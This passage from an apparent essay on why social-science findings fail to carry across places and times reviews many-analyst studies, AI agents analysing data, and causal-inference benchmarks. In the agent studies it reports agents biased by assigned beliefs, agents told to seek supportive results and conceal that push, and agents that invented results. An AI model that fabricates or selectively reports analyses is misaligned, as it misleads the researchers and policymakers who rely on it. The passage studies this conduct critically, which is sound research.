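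Vivalt also found that programmes had smaller effects when governments ran them than when academics or charities did. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues tested this in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018) by randomly assigning which organisation was in charge. Kenya's government planned to hire teachers on fixed-term contracts, who would cost less than civil servants and have a reason to work hard, since in theory schools could decline to renew their contracts. Of 192 schools, 64 got a contract teacher through the local branch of the charity World Vision, 64 got one through the government, and 64 got none. The contracts and timing were the same for both groups of teachers.

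Where World Vision ran the programme, test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations. Where the government ran it, the effect was smaller and indistinguishable from zero. Measured differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. A more likely explanation is that the teachers the government hired for the trial may have stopped believing that their jobs depended on their work. The government decided to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide before the trial had finished, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. The government also paid its teachers later than World Vision did, and test scores rose less in schools where pay was late. Bold and colleagues regard these explanations as more tentative than the main result.

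Reweighting by pupil characteristics couldn't have predicted this, because the lottery had already made the groups of schools similar. The difference that mattered was who could credibly enforce a contract. Earlier trials had estimated what contract teachers achieve under a particular kind of management, though a summary would usually leave the management out. Governments may still be able to expand successful programmes, and Bold and colleagues cite mass deworming campaigns that have worked. In their own trial, well-paid teachers supervised by trained parents raised scores by 0.4 standard deviations, but the government did not adopt that design for its national programme.

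Results also depend on the year of the study. In *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2019) examined the returns that farmers in India and Ghana get from spending on ploughing, seed and fertiliser. These returns depend heavily on the rain that falls afterwards. Rosenzweig and Udry estimated this effect, then used long rainfall records to simulate returns over many years. In both countries, a study of a single year had only a 5% chance of coming within 30 percentage points of the long-run average. The calculation already assumed that each study measured its own year's return perfectly, so interviewing more farmers who had the same weather would not help.

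Rosenzweig and Udry found similar patterns outside farming. A rise in oil prices between 1998 and 2000 raised the return to a year of schooling in Indonesian cities by about 2.5 percentage points, more than a third of its usual level. Small businesses in Sri Lanka got about a quarter less from extra capital in the dry season. Rosenzweig and Udry also cite an estimate that a well-known Kenyan study of deworming found effects up to twice as large as it would have in a year of normal rain, when children carry fewer worms.

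Margins of error usually leave out variation between places and times. Schorfheide and You (2025), in *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, used estimates from many studies to predict the results of later studies that checked them. The probabilities researchers had reported did not match how often the later results agreed.

### Why the causes themselves change

If rainfall varies around the same average from one generation to the next, farmers can learn what to expect from a long record, although climate change weakens even that assumption. People are harder to predict because they respond to policies, to descriptions of themselves and to research.

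In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation estimated under one policy may not survive a change of policy, because people adjust what they expect. His argument applies to the old idea that a government can buy lower unemployment with higher inflation. Suppose that

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in per cent. For decades prices have risen by about 2% a year and everyone expects 2%. In the odd year when inflation reached 4%, firms took the higher prices for higher demand and hired more people, so unemployment fell to 5%. A regression on these data correctly finds that 2 extra points of inflation went with 1 point less unemployment. If the government now aims for 4% every year, people come to expect 4%, and unemployment returns to 6%. The regression described the past accurately, but the policy it seemed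 to recommend destroyed the relation it had found.

The critique applies to any arrangement whose effect depends on what people expect of it. Someone who will receive $1,000 a month for three years may keep a job she would leave if the payments were for life. A trial of temporary payments therefore can't directly show what a permanent programme would do.

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a different kind of change, the looping effect. When experts classify people, the people may come to see themselves through the classification and behave differently, until the old description no longer fits them. His best-known example is multiple personality, a rare diagnosis until some sensational cases became famous in the 1970s. The first of those patients had two or three personalities each. As doctors, patients and television producers learned what a case was supposed to look like, the number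 grew, and Hacking reported that within a decade the average was 17.

Looping could also affect measures of flourishing. If more people come to understand a bad month as depression, they may answer surveys differently, and some may also feel and act differently, perhaps by seeking treatment. A researcher who compares depression in 1980 and 2020 to judge a policy would then be comparing two somewhat different things. Height is a safer basis for comparing distant decades, because classifying toddlers as stunted does not change how tall they grow.

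A finding can also stop holding because people read the research and act on it. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a trial showing that cholesterol predicts heart disease. Drug companies then rush to sell products that lower cholesterol, and the population in which it was a good predictor no longer exists. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) measured this kind of change in financial markets, using 97 variables that academic papers had found to predict share returns. After the original samples ended but before publication, the profits from trading on these variables were 26% lower than the papers had reported, possibly because the papers had overstated them. After publication, they were 58% lower. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop to investors who had read the papers.

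Few readers of research on institutions can gain as much from it as investors can from research on markets, so publishing it probably changes behavior less. Still, a government that reads that voters reward new schools may build them just before elections, and voters who notice may stop rewarding it.

The political scientist Kevin Munger uses the term "temporal validity" for whether a finding about one time holds at another. He argues that this is harder to establish than whether a finding holds in another place, because choosing a policy requires knowledge of the future, and nobody can collect data from it. In the example of the young and the old, a researcher could get the target population's age mix from a census, but no census exists yet for 2045. Munger studies social media, where the platforms and their users can change before a paper appears. He concludes that knowledge of such subjects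 decays, and that quick, repeatable studies may be more valuable than a single expensive experiment.

His argument does not show how fast knowledge decays in other fields. Demographers can predict the number of 40-year-olds in 2045 quite well, since those people are already alive, but their expectations and their government are much harder to predict.

### When more history makes the answer worse

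Researchers normally want as many years of data as they can get, because a longer record reduces the effect of chance. But if the causal relation has changed over that time, the extra years can mislead them.

In an invented example, a country has had a state pension for 125 years. For the first 100 years, old people without a pension had to live on their children's charity, and the pension raised recipients' satisfaction by 1.0 point. In the last 25 years, most old people have also had savings, and the pension has raised recipients' satisfaction by only 0.2 points. Each year of data gives an estimate of the pension's effect with a standard error of 0.5.

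- The last 25 years give an average of 0.2, with a standard error of 0.5 / √25 = 0.1.
- All 125 years give (100 × 1.0 + 25 × 0.2) / 125 = 0.84, with a standard error of about 0.045.

The longer record gives a more precise estimate, but one more than four times the present effect. Its usual 95% range runs from about 0.75 to 0.93, which excludes the present effect. Had the pension added 0.25 points in the first century, the full record would give 0.24, and the gain in precision would be worth the small error. How far back to go depends on how much the effect has changed. Researchers can see from the record that the two periods differ, but not whether next year will resemble the last 25.

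The first century of data still shows what a pension does for old people who have nothing else. For a poor country without a pension, those data may be more relevant than newer ones.

### Whether mechanisms and needs are more stable

A naturalist could reply that the things that make lives go well change much more slowly than the effects of institutions discussed here. People in every century have needed food, company and some security. If we know these needs and the mechanisms that meet them, we can work out what an institution will do in new circumstances. Lucas similarly recommended that economists build models on tastes and technology that don't change with policy. Udry (2024) lists two ways to generalise when effects vary, which are to repeat studies in many places and combine them, and to "tell stories", by which he means making models.

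Vivalt's collection provides a partial test. She could predict the direction of the effect at least 90% of the time for only a few programmes. Bed nets reduced malaria, paying parents to send their children to school raised enrolment, and text-message reminders raised attendance. In each of these, few steps separate the programme from its result. For loans and financial education, predictions were little better than a coin toss for most outcomes, and the effects depend on local markets and on what people do with the money. This fits the reply, although there are only three successes and she did not choose the programmes to test it.

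Deworming is a harder case for the reply. Pills kill worms everywhere, but in Vivalt's data the effect of deworming on children's weight varied greatly, because the benefit depends on things such as how many worms the children had. A health ministry that knows how the pills work can still count worms before it buys them. Similarly, Rosenzweig and Udry could correct for the weather only because they knew that crops need rain.

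Research on children in institutions tests more directly whether needs are stable. In the 1940s the psychoanalyst René Spitz found that babies in a foundling home, where each nurse looked after many, fell far behind babies whose mothers cared for them in a prison nursery. Some sixty years later, researchers in Bucharest randomly assigned 136 young children in Romanian institutions to foster care or to remain where they were. At four and a half, the children assigned to foster care scored about eight points higher on IQ tests. Although the two studies differ widely in time, place and method, both suggest that infants need steady care from a few people.

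Orphanages are not necessarily worse than the alternatives everywhere. Kathryn Whetten and colleagues (2009) compared orphaned and abandoned children aged 6 to 12 in five poorer countries, and found that those in institutions fared no worse on average than those in family homes. They could not assign children at random, and many of the children were probably past the age at which institutions do most damage. The families may also have been too poor to offer much more than an institution did. Children's needs seem to have stayed the same, while the effect of an institution depended on the child's age and on the care she would otherwise have had.

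The reply therefore works better for needs than for institutions. It also applies more easily to infants than to adults, whose needs may partly depend on the society that raised them. Nobody has evidence of similar quality on whether the need for a say in government stays the same across centuries.

### Moral claims about a time and place

If an arrangement's effects vary, a moral claim based on them may have to state the circumstances in which it holds. As far as the trial shows, "Contract teachers are good for Kenyan children" was true in schools where World Vision managed the teachers in 2010 and 2011, but not clearly true where the government managed them. The claim that elections are good for people may also need conditions about the press, the courts or the level of income.

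Boyd's theory allows an arrangement to do more good in one place or time than in another, because what it tends to do for people depends on its surroundings. This does not make goodness a matter of opinion. A dose of medicine can be right for an adult and wrong for a child, whatever anyone thinks. Someone who says that a state pension did more good in 1920 than in 2020 is applying one standard to two situations.

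Boyd also thought that the cluster of goods could change over time, which would be a deeper change than a pension becoming less useful. If a survey shows that an old arrangement no longer satisfies people, we can't tell from the survey alone whether their circumstances or their needs have changed.

Stating the circumstances in which a claim holds makes it more accurate but less useful to people in different circumstances. How much usefulness it loses depends on what produces the effect. Captivity, hunger and the sale of children harmed slaves in ways that depended little on the price of sugar or the expectations of voters, so the judgement that slavery is bad for slaves needs few conditions. The best level of unemployment benefit depends on wages, family structure and what people expect the government to do next, so researchers may have to reassess it every decade.

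## One dataset analysed by many human teams and AI agents

When two studies of unemployment benefit disagree, they usually cover different countries or decades, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the researchers. In a many-analyst study, the organisers give independent analysts the same data and hypothesis, let each decide how to test it, and compare the answers. Because the data are the same, any differences must come from the analysts' choices or mistakes.

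In the first well-known study of this kind, published in 2018, 29 teams tested whether football referees are more likely to send off dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they are, and nine did not. In another study, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, no two teams prepared the scans in the same way.

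### Immigration and support for the welfare state

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser had suggested that ethnic diversity helps explain why the United States has a smaller welfare state than Europe. If they are right, a country may find it hard to combine generous benefits with open borders, which matters for judging either policy.

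The study recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams, and 83% of the researchers had taught data analysis. The teams received surveys from 31 mostly rich countries, taken in up to five years between 1985 and 2016. The surveys asked whether the government should be responsible for six things, such as health care, pensions and housing. The teams also received figures on immigrants' share of each country's population (the stock) and on net arrivals (the flow). Each team first reproduced part of an earlier study that had found little support for the hypothesis, then submitted a plan for its own analysis before running it. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to be published.

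Seventy-one teams produced numerical results from 1,253 statistical models. About a quarter of the estimates were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17% were positive and significant. The rest could not be distinguished from zero. The teams also stated 89 conclusions, with some giving separate ones for stock and flow. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

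Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain why the teams' estimates differed. They listed 166 decisions, such as which countries to include and which statistical method to use, and tested whether the 107 made by at least three teams predicted the estimates. The research design explained 2.6% of the variance, and the researchers' expertise and beliefs explained at most 1.2%. About 95% remained unexplained.

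Despite that figure, the teams' choices must determine their results, because anyone who runs a team's code on the data gets that team's numbers. But the choices act in combination, and estimating their combined effects with a regression takes many cases. The researchers had 107 decisions and only 87 cases. Economists face much the same problem when they have more possible causes of growth than countries.

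In Sierra Leone, a plan written in advance prevented Casey and colleagues from picking favourable outcomes after seeing the results. The 73 teams also had plans, but their results diverged, partly because they had planned different analyses. A plan limits the choices of the researcher who wrote it, but it does not show readers what an equally competent researcher would have planned.

### Did the teams answer the same question?

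In 2021 the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the football data and argued that the 29 teams had diverged mainly because they understood the question differently. One question is whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, and another is whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently by skin colour. The answers can differ if dark-skinned players more often play in positions where fouls are common. When Auspurg and Brüderl fixed one question and defined the effect precisely, the results fell within a narrow range.

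Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, made a similar objection to the immigration study. Two measures of immigration and six kinds of policy already give 12 hypotheses, and some teams compared countries with one another while others compared each country with its own past. A finding that support for public pensions is lower in countries with many immigrants does not contradict a finding that support for public health care rises when immigrants arrive, because the estimands differ. Engzell also pointed out that most estimates were close to zero, as in the earlier study, so the exercise could count as a successful replication.

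Engzell added that much of the variation was between models from the same team, which researchers routinely report. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) put the variation between teams at 11.2% of the total. They thought this far from trivial, because readers usually remember a paper's one conclusion and the teams' conclusions differed widely. Still, nearly 89% of the variation was within teams, which supports Engzell's reading of the numbers. Breznau and Rinke agreed that more precise estimands might reduce the variation, but said there was not enough evidence to know by how much.

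The objection is encouraging for someone planning a study, who can define the effect precisely before starting, but it is less help to someone reading the existing literature. Some studies found that people were more satisfied under large welfare states and others found that they were less satisfied, but these studies also measured the welfare state in different ways, and their titles did not make this obvious.

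### Did researchers find what they hoped to find?

Before the teams in the immigration study analysed the data, their members said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The 2022 paper found no significant link between these attitudes and the results, but Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used the same experiment and found one. On a standardised scale, pro-immigration teams estimated an average effect of 0.014, moderate teams −0.008 and anti-immigration teams −0.019. The gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams was 0.033 in the raw data and 0.085 (standard error 0.031) when they adjusted for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines.

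Borjas and Breznau explain the conflict with the 2022 paper as a case of controlling for a mediator. That paper's main regression included both the teams' attitudes and their choices of statistical model, although attitudes may affect the results through those choices. Borjas and Breznau found that five design choices accounted for about two thirds of the gap. On this account, attitudes may influence which model a team chooses but make no difference among teams that choose the same one.

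This does not fully explain the disagreement, because the 2022 paper also compared attitudes directly with each team's average estimate, without holding model choices constant, and found no significant correlation. The later result depends on adjusting for discipline. Borjas and Breznau treat discipline as a confounder because sociologists and economists learn different methods and may also differ in their politics. That is reasonable, but the finding then also depends on how one classifies disciplines.

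Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but objected to the classification, which had put some teams in categories of their own. When a regression gives each category its own constant, the constant for a one-team category absorbs whatever that team found, so the team contributes nothing to the estimated link. This effectively removed 80 estimates from four teams whose results went against the claim. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected the coding, the link was no longer statistically significant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes further checks from their comment, in which 81 reasonable alternative analyses also showed no significant link and only the original version and two close variants showed one.

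So the evidence that these researchers' politics shaped their findings is sensitive to analytic choices. The evidence that politics had no influence is also weak, because with 71 teams a correlation has to exceed about 0.23 to be significant at the 5% level, and few of the teams opposed immigration. Experimenters can't randomly assign opinions to researchers, so the influence of opinions is hard to separate from that of education and career.

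### AI agents with opposite beliefs

An experimenter can assign a point of view to an AI agent, a language model that can run code and carry out multi-step tasks by itself. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the immigration surveys and asked how immigration affects support for social programmes. Some agents' instructions described a scientist who wants tougher immigration laws and believes that immigration undermines support for redistribution. Others described a scientist with the opposite views. The researchers told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and told none to reach a particular result.

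Each agent worked in ten rounds, fitting ten models in each and using the results to decide what to try next. At the end it chose one of its 100 models as its main finding. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each belief. They did the same for three other questions (coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight), which made 160 reports in all.

Agents with pro-immigration instructions tended to report that immigration raises support for the welfare state, while those with anti-immigration instructions tended to report the reverse. Their average estimates differed by 0.020, so if immigrants rose from 10% to 11% of the population, the two groups' predictions for support would differ by two percentage points. Agents with opposite beliefs also differed on the other three questions.

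Miao and colleagues compare the 0.020 gap between the two groups of agents with a gap of 0.028 among 42 human teams, and conclude that the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap. This comparison is loose, because they classified the human teams by whether they believed the hypothesis, whereas Borjas and Breznau classified them by their attitudes to immigration policy. The two figures may also be in different units. Miao and colleagues cite one human estimate of −0.35, which on the agents' scale would mean that support falls by 35 points for every extra point of immigration. That is implausible, so the human figures are probably in standard deviations. The gap between the two groups of agents does not depend on this comparison.

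To check whether the agents were responding to something real, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, so that Sweden's figures for one year might end up attached to Japan. This removed any link between immigration and attitudes except what chance produced. The two groups still differed by 0.008, or 40% of the original gap.

### How the gap grew

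In many-analyst studies with human teams, researchers mostly see the models that the teams submit. The agents recorded every model they fitted, so Miao and colleagues could track how the agents' results diverged. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap widened over the ten rounds. It widened again when the agents chose their main finding, because they tended to pick a model that favoured their assigned belief more than their average tenth-round model did.

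The records also show two agents fitting simple regressions and finding much the same small negative association. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries had produced it, and decided to add a constant for each country and each survey year. Both responses are defensible, and cross-country studies of democracy have shown that the suspicion is reasonable. But raising it mainly when the result is unwelcome biases the findings.

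Miao and colleagues pooled the models from these agents with those from neutral agents. Of the 4,392 models that passed a review, 71% gave a negative estimate. Models that used the stock of immigrants usually gave negative estimates, while models that used the flow were much more likely to give positive ones, and the pro-immigration agents used the flow more often. In Engzell's terms, the agents drifted towards the question whose answer favoured their position. But similar gaps appeared when every agent had to estimate the same quantity, the effect of the immigrant stock on a combined measure of support, so different questions explain only part of the divergence.

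Most of the final reports passed review, so a reader would have had little warning that they disagreed. An AI reviewer, which ran on a different model from the agents, found no serious error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and it passed reports from opposing sides at similar rates. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics also judged each of 40 analyses, without knowing that an AI had produced them. In 31 of the 40 cases (78%), at least two of the three passed the analysis.

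The pass rates overstate the evidence that the analyses were sound. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and the AI agreed with their majority on 28 of the 40 cases (70%). Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would agree about as often. The reviewers also saw only a summary of the chosen model, much as a journal reader does, so they could not know about the 99 other models.

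The experiment shows that these data permit opposite answers and that agents can be led towards either. It is weaker evidence about human researchers. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how partisans argue, so an agent assigned an opinion may act more like a partisan than most people with that opinion would.

### Belief and the instruction to find support

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, distinguished between holding a belief and looking for support for it. They gave agents the football data, American election surveys about television news and political views, and a randomised trial of AI tools for programmers. Unlike the human teams, all the agents had to estimate a stated quantity. One group got neutral instructions, a second was told that the hypothesis was implausible, and a third that it was probably true. A fourth was told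 to search for the strongest defensible evidence for it. A fifth was pressed harder for a supportive result and told not to mention this in its reports.

Four language models, all now old, made 4,946 runs. An AI auditor read each run's complete record and judged 3,303 of them (67%) valid. It rejected runs for reasons such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. It rejected a little over a fifth of the runs given neutral, sceptical or hopeful instructions, and more than half of those told to seek support.

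Agents with the most confirmation-seeking instructions were more likely to declare the hypothesis supported than agents with the sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points for the television data and 66 for the programming trial. Removing the invalid runs narrowed such differences but did not eliminate them. The programming trial had the largest difference even though random assignment had made its groups comparable. Analysts still had to decide how to treat tasks recorded as taking no time and which characteristics of the programmers to adjust for.

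Believing the hypothesis made much less difference. The sceptical and hopeful agents reached fairly similar verdicts, which Bertran and colleagues compare to the weak link between prior beliefs and results in the human studies. Miao and colleagues cite this experiment and one by Samuel Asher and colleagues on whether coding agents p-hack, meaning they try analyses until one gives a significant result. Miao and colleagues summarise both studies as finding that agents inflated estimates when explicitly pushed to, but shifted them only modestly when they merely knew which direction to expect. They argue that their own experiment shows that belief is enough to inflate estimates without an explicit push.

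The studies differ in ways that make their results easier to reconcile. In the first round of the experiment by Miao and colleagues, beliefs made almost no difference. The gap appeared as agents saw successive sets of results, and every round began with an instruction to recall their perspective. The descriptions of the scientists also told agents to analyse the data from that perspective and trust their own judgement about which findings were credible, which goes somewhat beyond giving them a belief. Bertran and colleagues did not require agents to produce a hundred models and choose among them. They also looked mainly at verdicts and p-values, and a modest shift in an estimate need not change a verdict.

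The experiments differ in all these ways at once and used different language models, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. The length of the search is a plausible candidate. If so, a researcher who tells an AI assistant once that she expects a positive effect will probably distort the answer only a little. She could distort it much more by asking the assistant to reconsider every disappointing result, even if she never asks for a particular finding.

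### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the results that other analysts could have got from the same data. They call it the m-value, short for multiverse value. A p-value takes one analysis as given and asks how often chance would produce a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. An m-value takes the data as given and asks how often a different defensible analysis would produce a result at least as extreme. The calculation has three steps:

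1. Agents with opposing and neutral beliefs analyse the data many times and record every model.
2. A reviewer removes the models with serious errors.
3. The researcher finds the share of the remaining results at or below the reported one and the share at or above it, takes the smaller share and doubles it.

If 66 of the 4,392 immigration models gave a result at or below the reported one, that share would be 1.5% and the m-value would be 0.03. Sala-i-Martin similarly looked at the whole spread of growth regressions, but his computer ran every combination on a list, whereas the agents choose which models to try.

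For the immigration question, the middle 95% of the agents' t-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9. The same data could therefore yield a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of effect sizes covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single model, so the usual margin of error left out most of the uncertainty.

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 models from the human teams. If the human models had been like the agents', about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant models, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider these results consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams.

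A more innocent explanation is that some human teams treated respondents as independent cases, which makes t-statistics too large. The respondents are not independent, because everyone surveyed in one country in one year has the same immigration figure. The agents' models went through a step that repaired such errors, but Miao and colleagues do not describe a similar repair for the human teams' models. The human teams also had little reason to select their results, since they had submitted plans in advance and would become co-authors whatever they found.

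An m-value also depends on who does the sampling. Miao and colleagues stress that it is relative to a stated set of analyses and that the agents' instructions affect it. When they rebuilt the set with another company's model, the human results ranked in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93). This is reassuring, but both models were probably trained on much of the same statistical literature and may tend to make the same analytical choices.

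Even a perfectly measured m-value would not show whether a result is true. In the hypothetical world where democracy made countries rich, suppose 98 of 100 analysts controlled for wealth and found no effect, while two compared the countries directly and found the correct effect of 1.2. The correct result would have an m-value of 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, so a reader who distrusted small m-values would reject it.

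### What changes when analysis is cheap

An agent fitted 100 models in about 15 minutes, at a cost of about $1.68. Selective reporting used to take time and some skill, which limited how many analyses a researcher could try before choosing one. Now someone who wants a particular conclusion can have agents fit thousands of models overnight and publish the one that best supports it, with a sensible justification for each analytical choice.

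The low price of agents also helps sceptics. All the agents' immigration models cost about $100, while the original study needed 161 researchers. Readers could use agents to check a published finding, as Bertran and colleagues show. They gave agents the documented method of one team from the football study and let them fill in whatever the description left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices had mattered little. If the estimates had varied widely, readers could have used the records to find which choices were responsible. Some choices, such as which policies count as the welfare state, also involve judgements about what matters, and a range of results lets readers see what follows from each.

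Catching a selective analyst requires a record of the analyses they tried. Bertran and colleagues' auditor rejected many of the confirmation-seeking runs because it could read everything the agents had done, whereas a journal's reviewers usually see only the paper. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish the exact prompts they gave their agents, together with the code, the data and the range of results. This would not expose someone who deleted the unwelcome runs, but anyone with the data could still repeat the analysis and see where the published result falls within the range they get.

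Agents can do this only where the data are public, and how well it works depends on how well they design research. It also cannot make up for weak data. More analyses of the immigration surveys would show the range of possible answers in more detail, but they would all still compare a few dozen countries to which immigrants were not randomly assigned.

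## How well AI systems infer causes from social data

An AI agent can reanalyse a published study for a few dollars, but the result is only as good as the comparison the agent chooses. Researchers test these choices with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with agreed answers. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a score describes one model at one date, and most of the models tested so far already have successors. We can often learn more from the mistakes than from the scores. Later models may stop confusing mediators with confounders, but they will still be unable to control for variables that nobody recorded.

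### Choosing a research design

Sawarni and colleagues collected 174 causal questions and 139 real datasets from published research and textbooks. Most came from political science papers in replication projects, including those of Lal, Chiu and their colleagues. GPT-5.3 received each question with the data and a description of the columns. It had to name the design, the estimand, the treatment, the outcome, the control variables and details such as the instrument or threshold, then write and run code to estimate the effect.

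| Design | Right design named | Every detail right | Median error of the estimate | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment for recorded confounders | 40.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% | 40 |
| Instrumental variable | 86.4% | 36.4% | 50.1% | 22 |
| Difference-in-differences | 94.0% | 59.7% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Regression discontinuity | 95.5% | 11.4% | 21.0% | 44 |
| All, including one randomised trial | 81.0% | 37.9% | 13.5% | 174 |

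The 40% for adjustment studies looks like the worst result because it counts one mistake 24 times. All 24 misses involve the same textbook dataset, about whether home visits by specialists improved infants' later test scores. GPT-5.3 took it for a randomised trial and controlled for nothing, although the file listed 25 background characteristics. The data came from a randomised trial, but a statistician later removed some of the treated families to create a confounded comparison for testing methods. Excluding these 24 questions, GPT-5.3 named the right design in 141 of 150 cases (94%) and got every detail right in 66 (44%).

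The 11.4% score for regression discontinuity is also partly an artefact of terminology. In 28 of the 44 questions, the model chose the right design but called the estimand a "local average treatment effect". Sawarni and colleagues reserve that term for designs with an instrument, but many econometricians also use it for the effect at a threshold.

Errors about control variables matter more. The model left out necessary controls in 42 questions and included harmful ones, such as mediators, in 10. For a study of whether parliamentary quotas for women change health spending, the model controlled for nothing, while the reference design controlled for earlier levels of democracy, aid and trade, among other things. Another study was about whether having more sisters changes men's views of gender roles. Parents who want a son may keep having children until they get one, so the researchers used the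 sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as an instrument. GPT-5.3 did not find the instrument and compared men who had more sisters with men who had fewer.

Its estimates were still often close. They fell within the reference's 95% confidence interval in 83.3% of the questions, and both results clearly pointed in opposite directions in only two. A different design can still produce a similar estimate, and some intervals are wide enough to include many wrong answers.

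An answer that differs from the reference is not always wrong, because the benchmark accepts only one design per question, and the many-analyst studies showed how often competent researchers choose different ones. An answer that matches the reference can also be wrong. Sawarni and colleagues kept only papers with a clear and defensible design, but Lal's replications suggest that published instrumental variable estimates tend to be too large. The benchmark also contains no question whose correct answer is that the data cannot identify the effect. Someone who knew only the table of 100 hypothetical countries should give that answer, and these tests do not show whether GPT-5.3 would give it.

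Older models had more trouble choosing the method itself. *CauSciBench*, published by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues at a machine-learning conference in 2026, tested models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and o3 on more than 300 questions and concluded that choosing the method was the main bottleneck. GPT-5-mini averaged 54 out of 100 for choosing the method on data from real studies and 82 on textbook and simulated data. Real data are messier, and textbook examples are also more likely to appear many times in the models' training text.

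These models often resorted to an ordinary regression. One question, from a study by the economist David Card, was how much education raises earnings. Able young people may stay in school longer and earn more anyway, and an ordinary regression would count any advantage they already had as an effect of schooling. To avoid this, Card used living near a four-year college as an instrument.

AI systems do much better on statistical traps when given hints. Du and colleagues wrote five versions of each question in their benchmark, from one that named the confounder to one with no guidance. The best of their ten models, o4-mini, could run code and scored 57% when the confounder was named and 33% with no guidance. They also gave some models real figures on research grants in the Netherlands, where men had a higher success rate than women. Every model they tried explained the gap by bias against women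 or by women applying to more competitive fields. A careful analysis supported neither explanation, because the differences within fields were small enough to be chance. All these models are now old, but the problem is a general one, because language models can always produce a plausible explanation of a pattern, even one that may be due to chance.

Someone advising a government usually has to propose a study design before anyone has collected data. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models do this, using 744 published policy studies. The researchers gave each model a description of the policy, its setting and the aim of the research, then compared the model's proposed design with the published one. They based their main results on 74 studies from 2025, to limit the chance that models remembered the published designs. GPT-5.1 scored highest, with 0.578 out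 of 1 overall, but only 49.3% for the type of design.

Difference-in-differences was the published design in 42 of the 74 studies. On a strict count, always proposing it would have been right 57% of the time, more often than any of the models was without extra help. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a description of a policy may not reveal whether the government used a threshold or which regions kept records, and the published design is rarely the only sound one.

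### Whether a finding carries over

A government that wants to copy a policy has to decide how far a study from another country applies to its own. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, built a test of this judgment from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. They used AI models to extract 10,490 findings, and economists checked a sample. Each finding has a setting, a treatment, an outcome and one of four results: a significant increase, a significant decrease, no significant effect, or mixed effects.

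In the main test, a model reads the result of one study and predicts the result of a related one in a different setting. In one example, the first study found that larger subsidies made people in a Chinese province more likely to buy insurance. The model then has to predict how larger subsidies affected take-up in a subsidised American insurance exchange. The current version of the benchmark contains 415 pairs of studies, and the two results agree in 291 of them. The table shows the average accuracy of 19 models.

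| | Results agree (291 pairs) | Results differ (124 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the related study | 83.3% | 55.8% | 75.1% |
| With the related study | 87.7% | 44.3% | 74.75% |
| Copying the related study's result | 100% | 0% | 70.1% |

Reading the related study made the models more accurate when its result held in the new setting and less accurate when it did not. Some loss in the second case is reasonable, because nobody knows in advance which pairs differ, and since results agreed in 70% of them, a sensible forecaster leans towards the earlier finding. But a forecaster who used the earlier finding well would have become more accurate overall, and the models did not.

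Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the average. It was right in 80.6% of the pairs where the results differed and in 90.6% of all pairs. In the pairs that differed, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 66.1% and GPT-5.2 in only 47.6%. Lee and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the benchmark does not show whether other recent models have caught up with Gemini. Longer reasoning did not reliably help the models they tested. Two older models agreed with a false version of the earlier result more often when they reasoned for longer.

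A model might do well because it remembers the second paper. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 101 pairs whose second paper appeared after August 2025. Average accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 90.6% to 82.2%, but the new pairs may also have been harder. In a separate test, models from the large companies could name the title, an author and the journal behind a finding in about 23% of cases, but the models that did this more often were not reliably more accurate. This does not rule out memory, because a model can learn a finding from reviews and news reports without being able to name the paper.

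Three economists answered ten questions of each kind. They were right about 70% of the time on the pairs overall, and the models from the large companies averaged 69% on the same questions. The economists did better than the models where the results differed (47% against 36%) and much worse when the earlier result was false (23% against 50%). With so few people and questions, these figures are only a sign that the task is hard for experts too.

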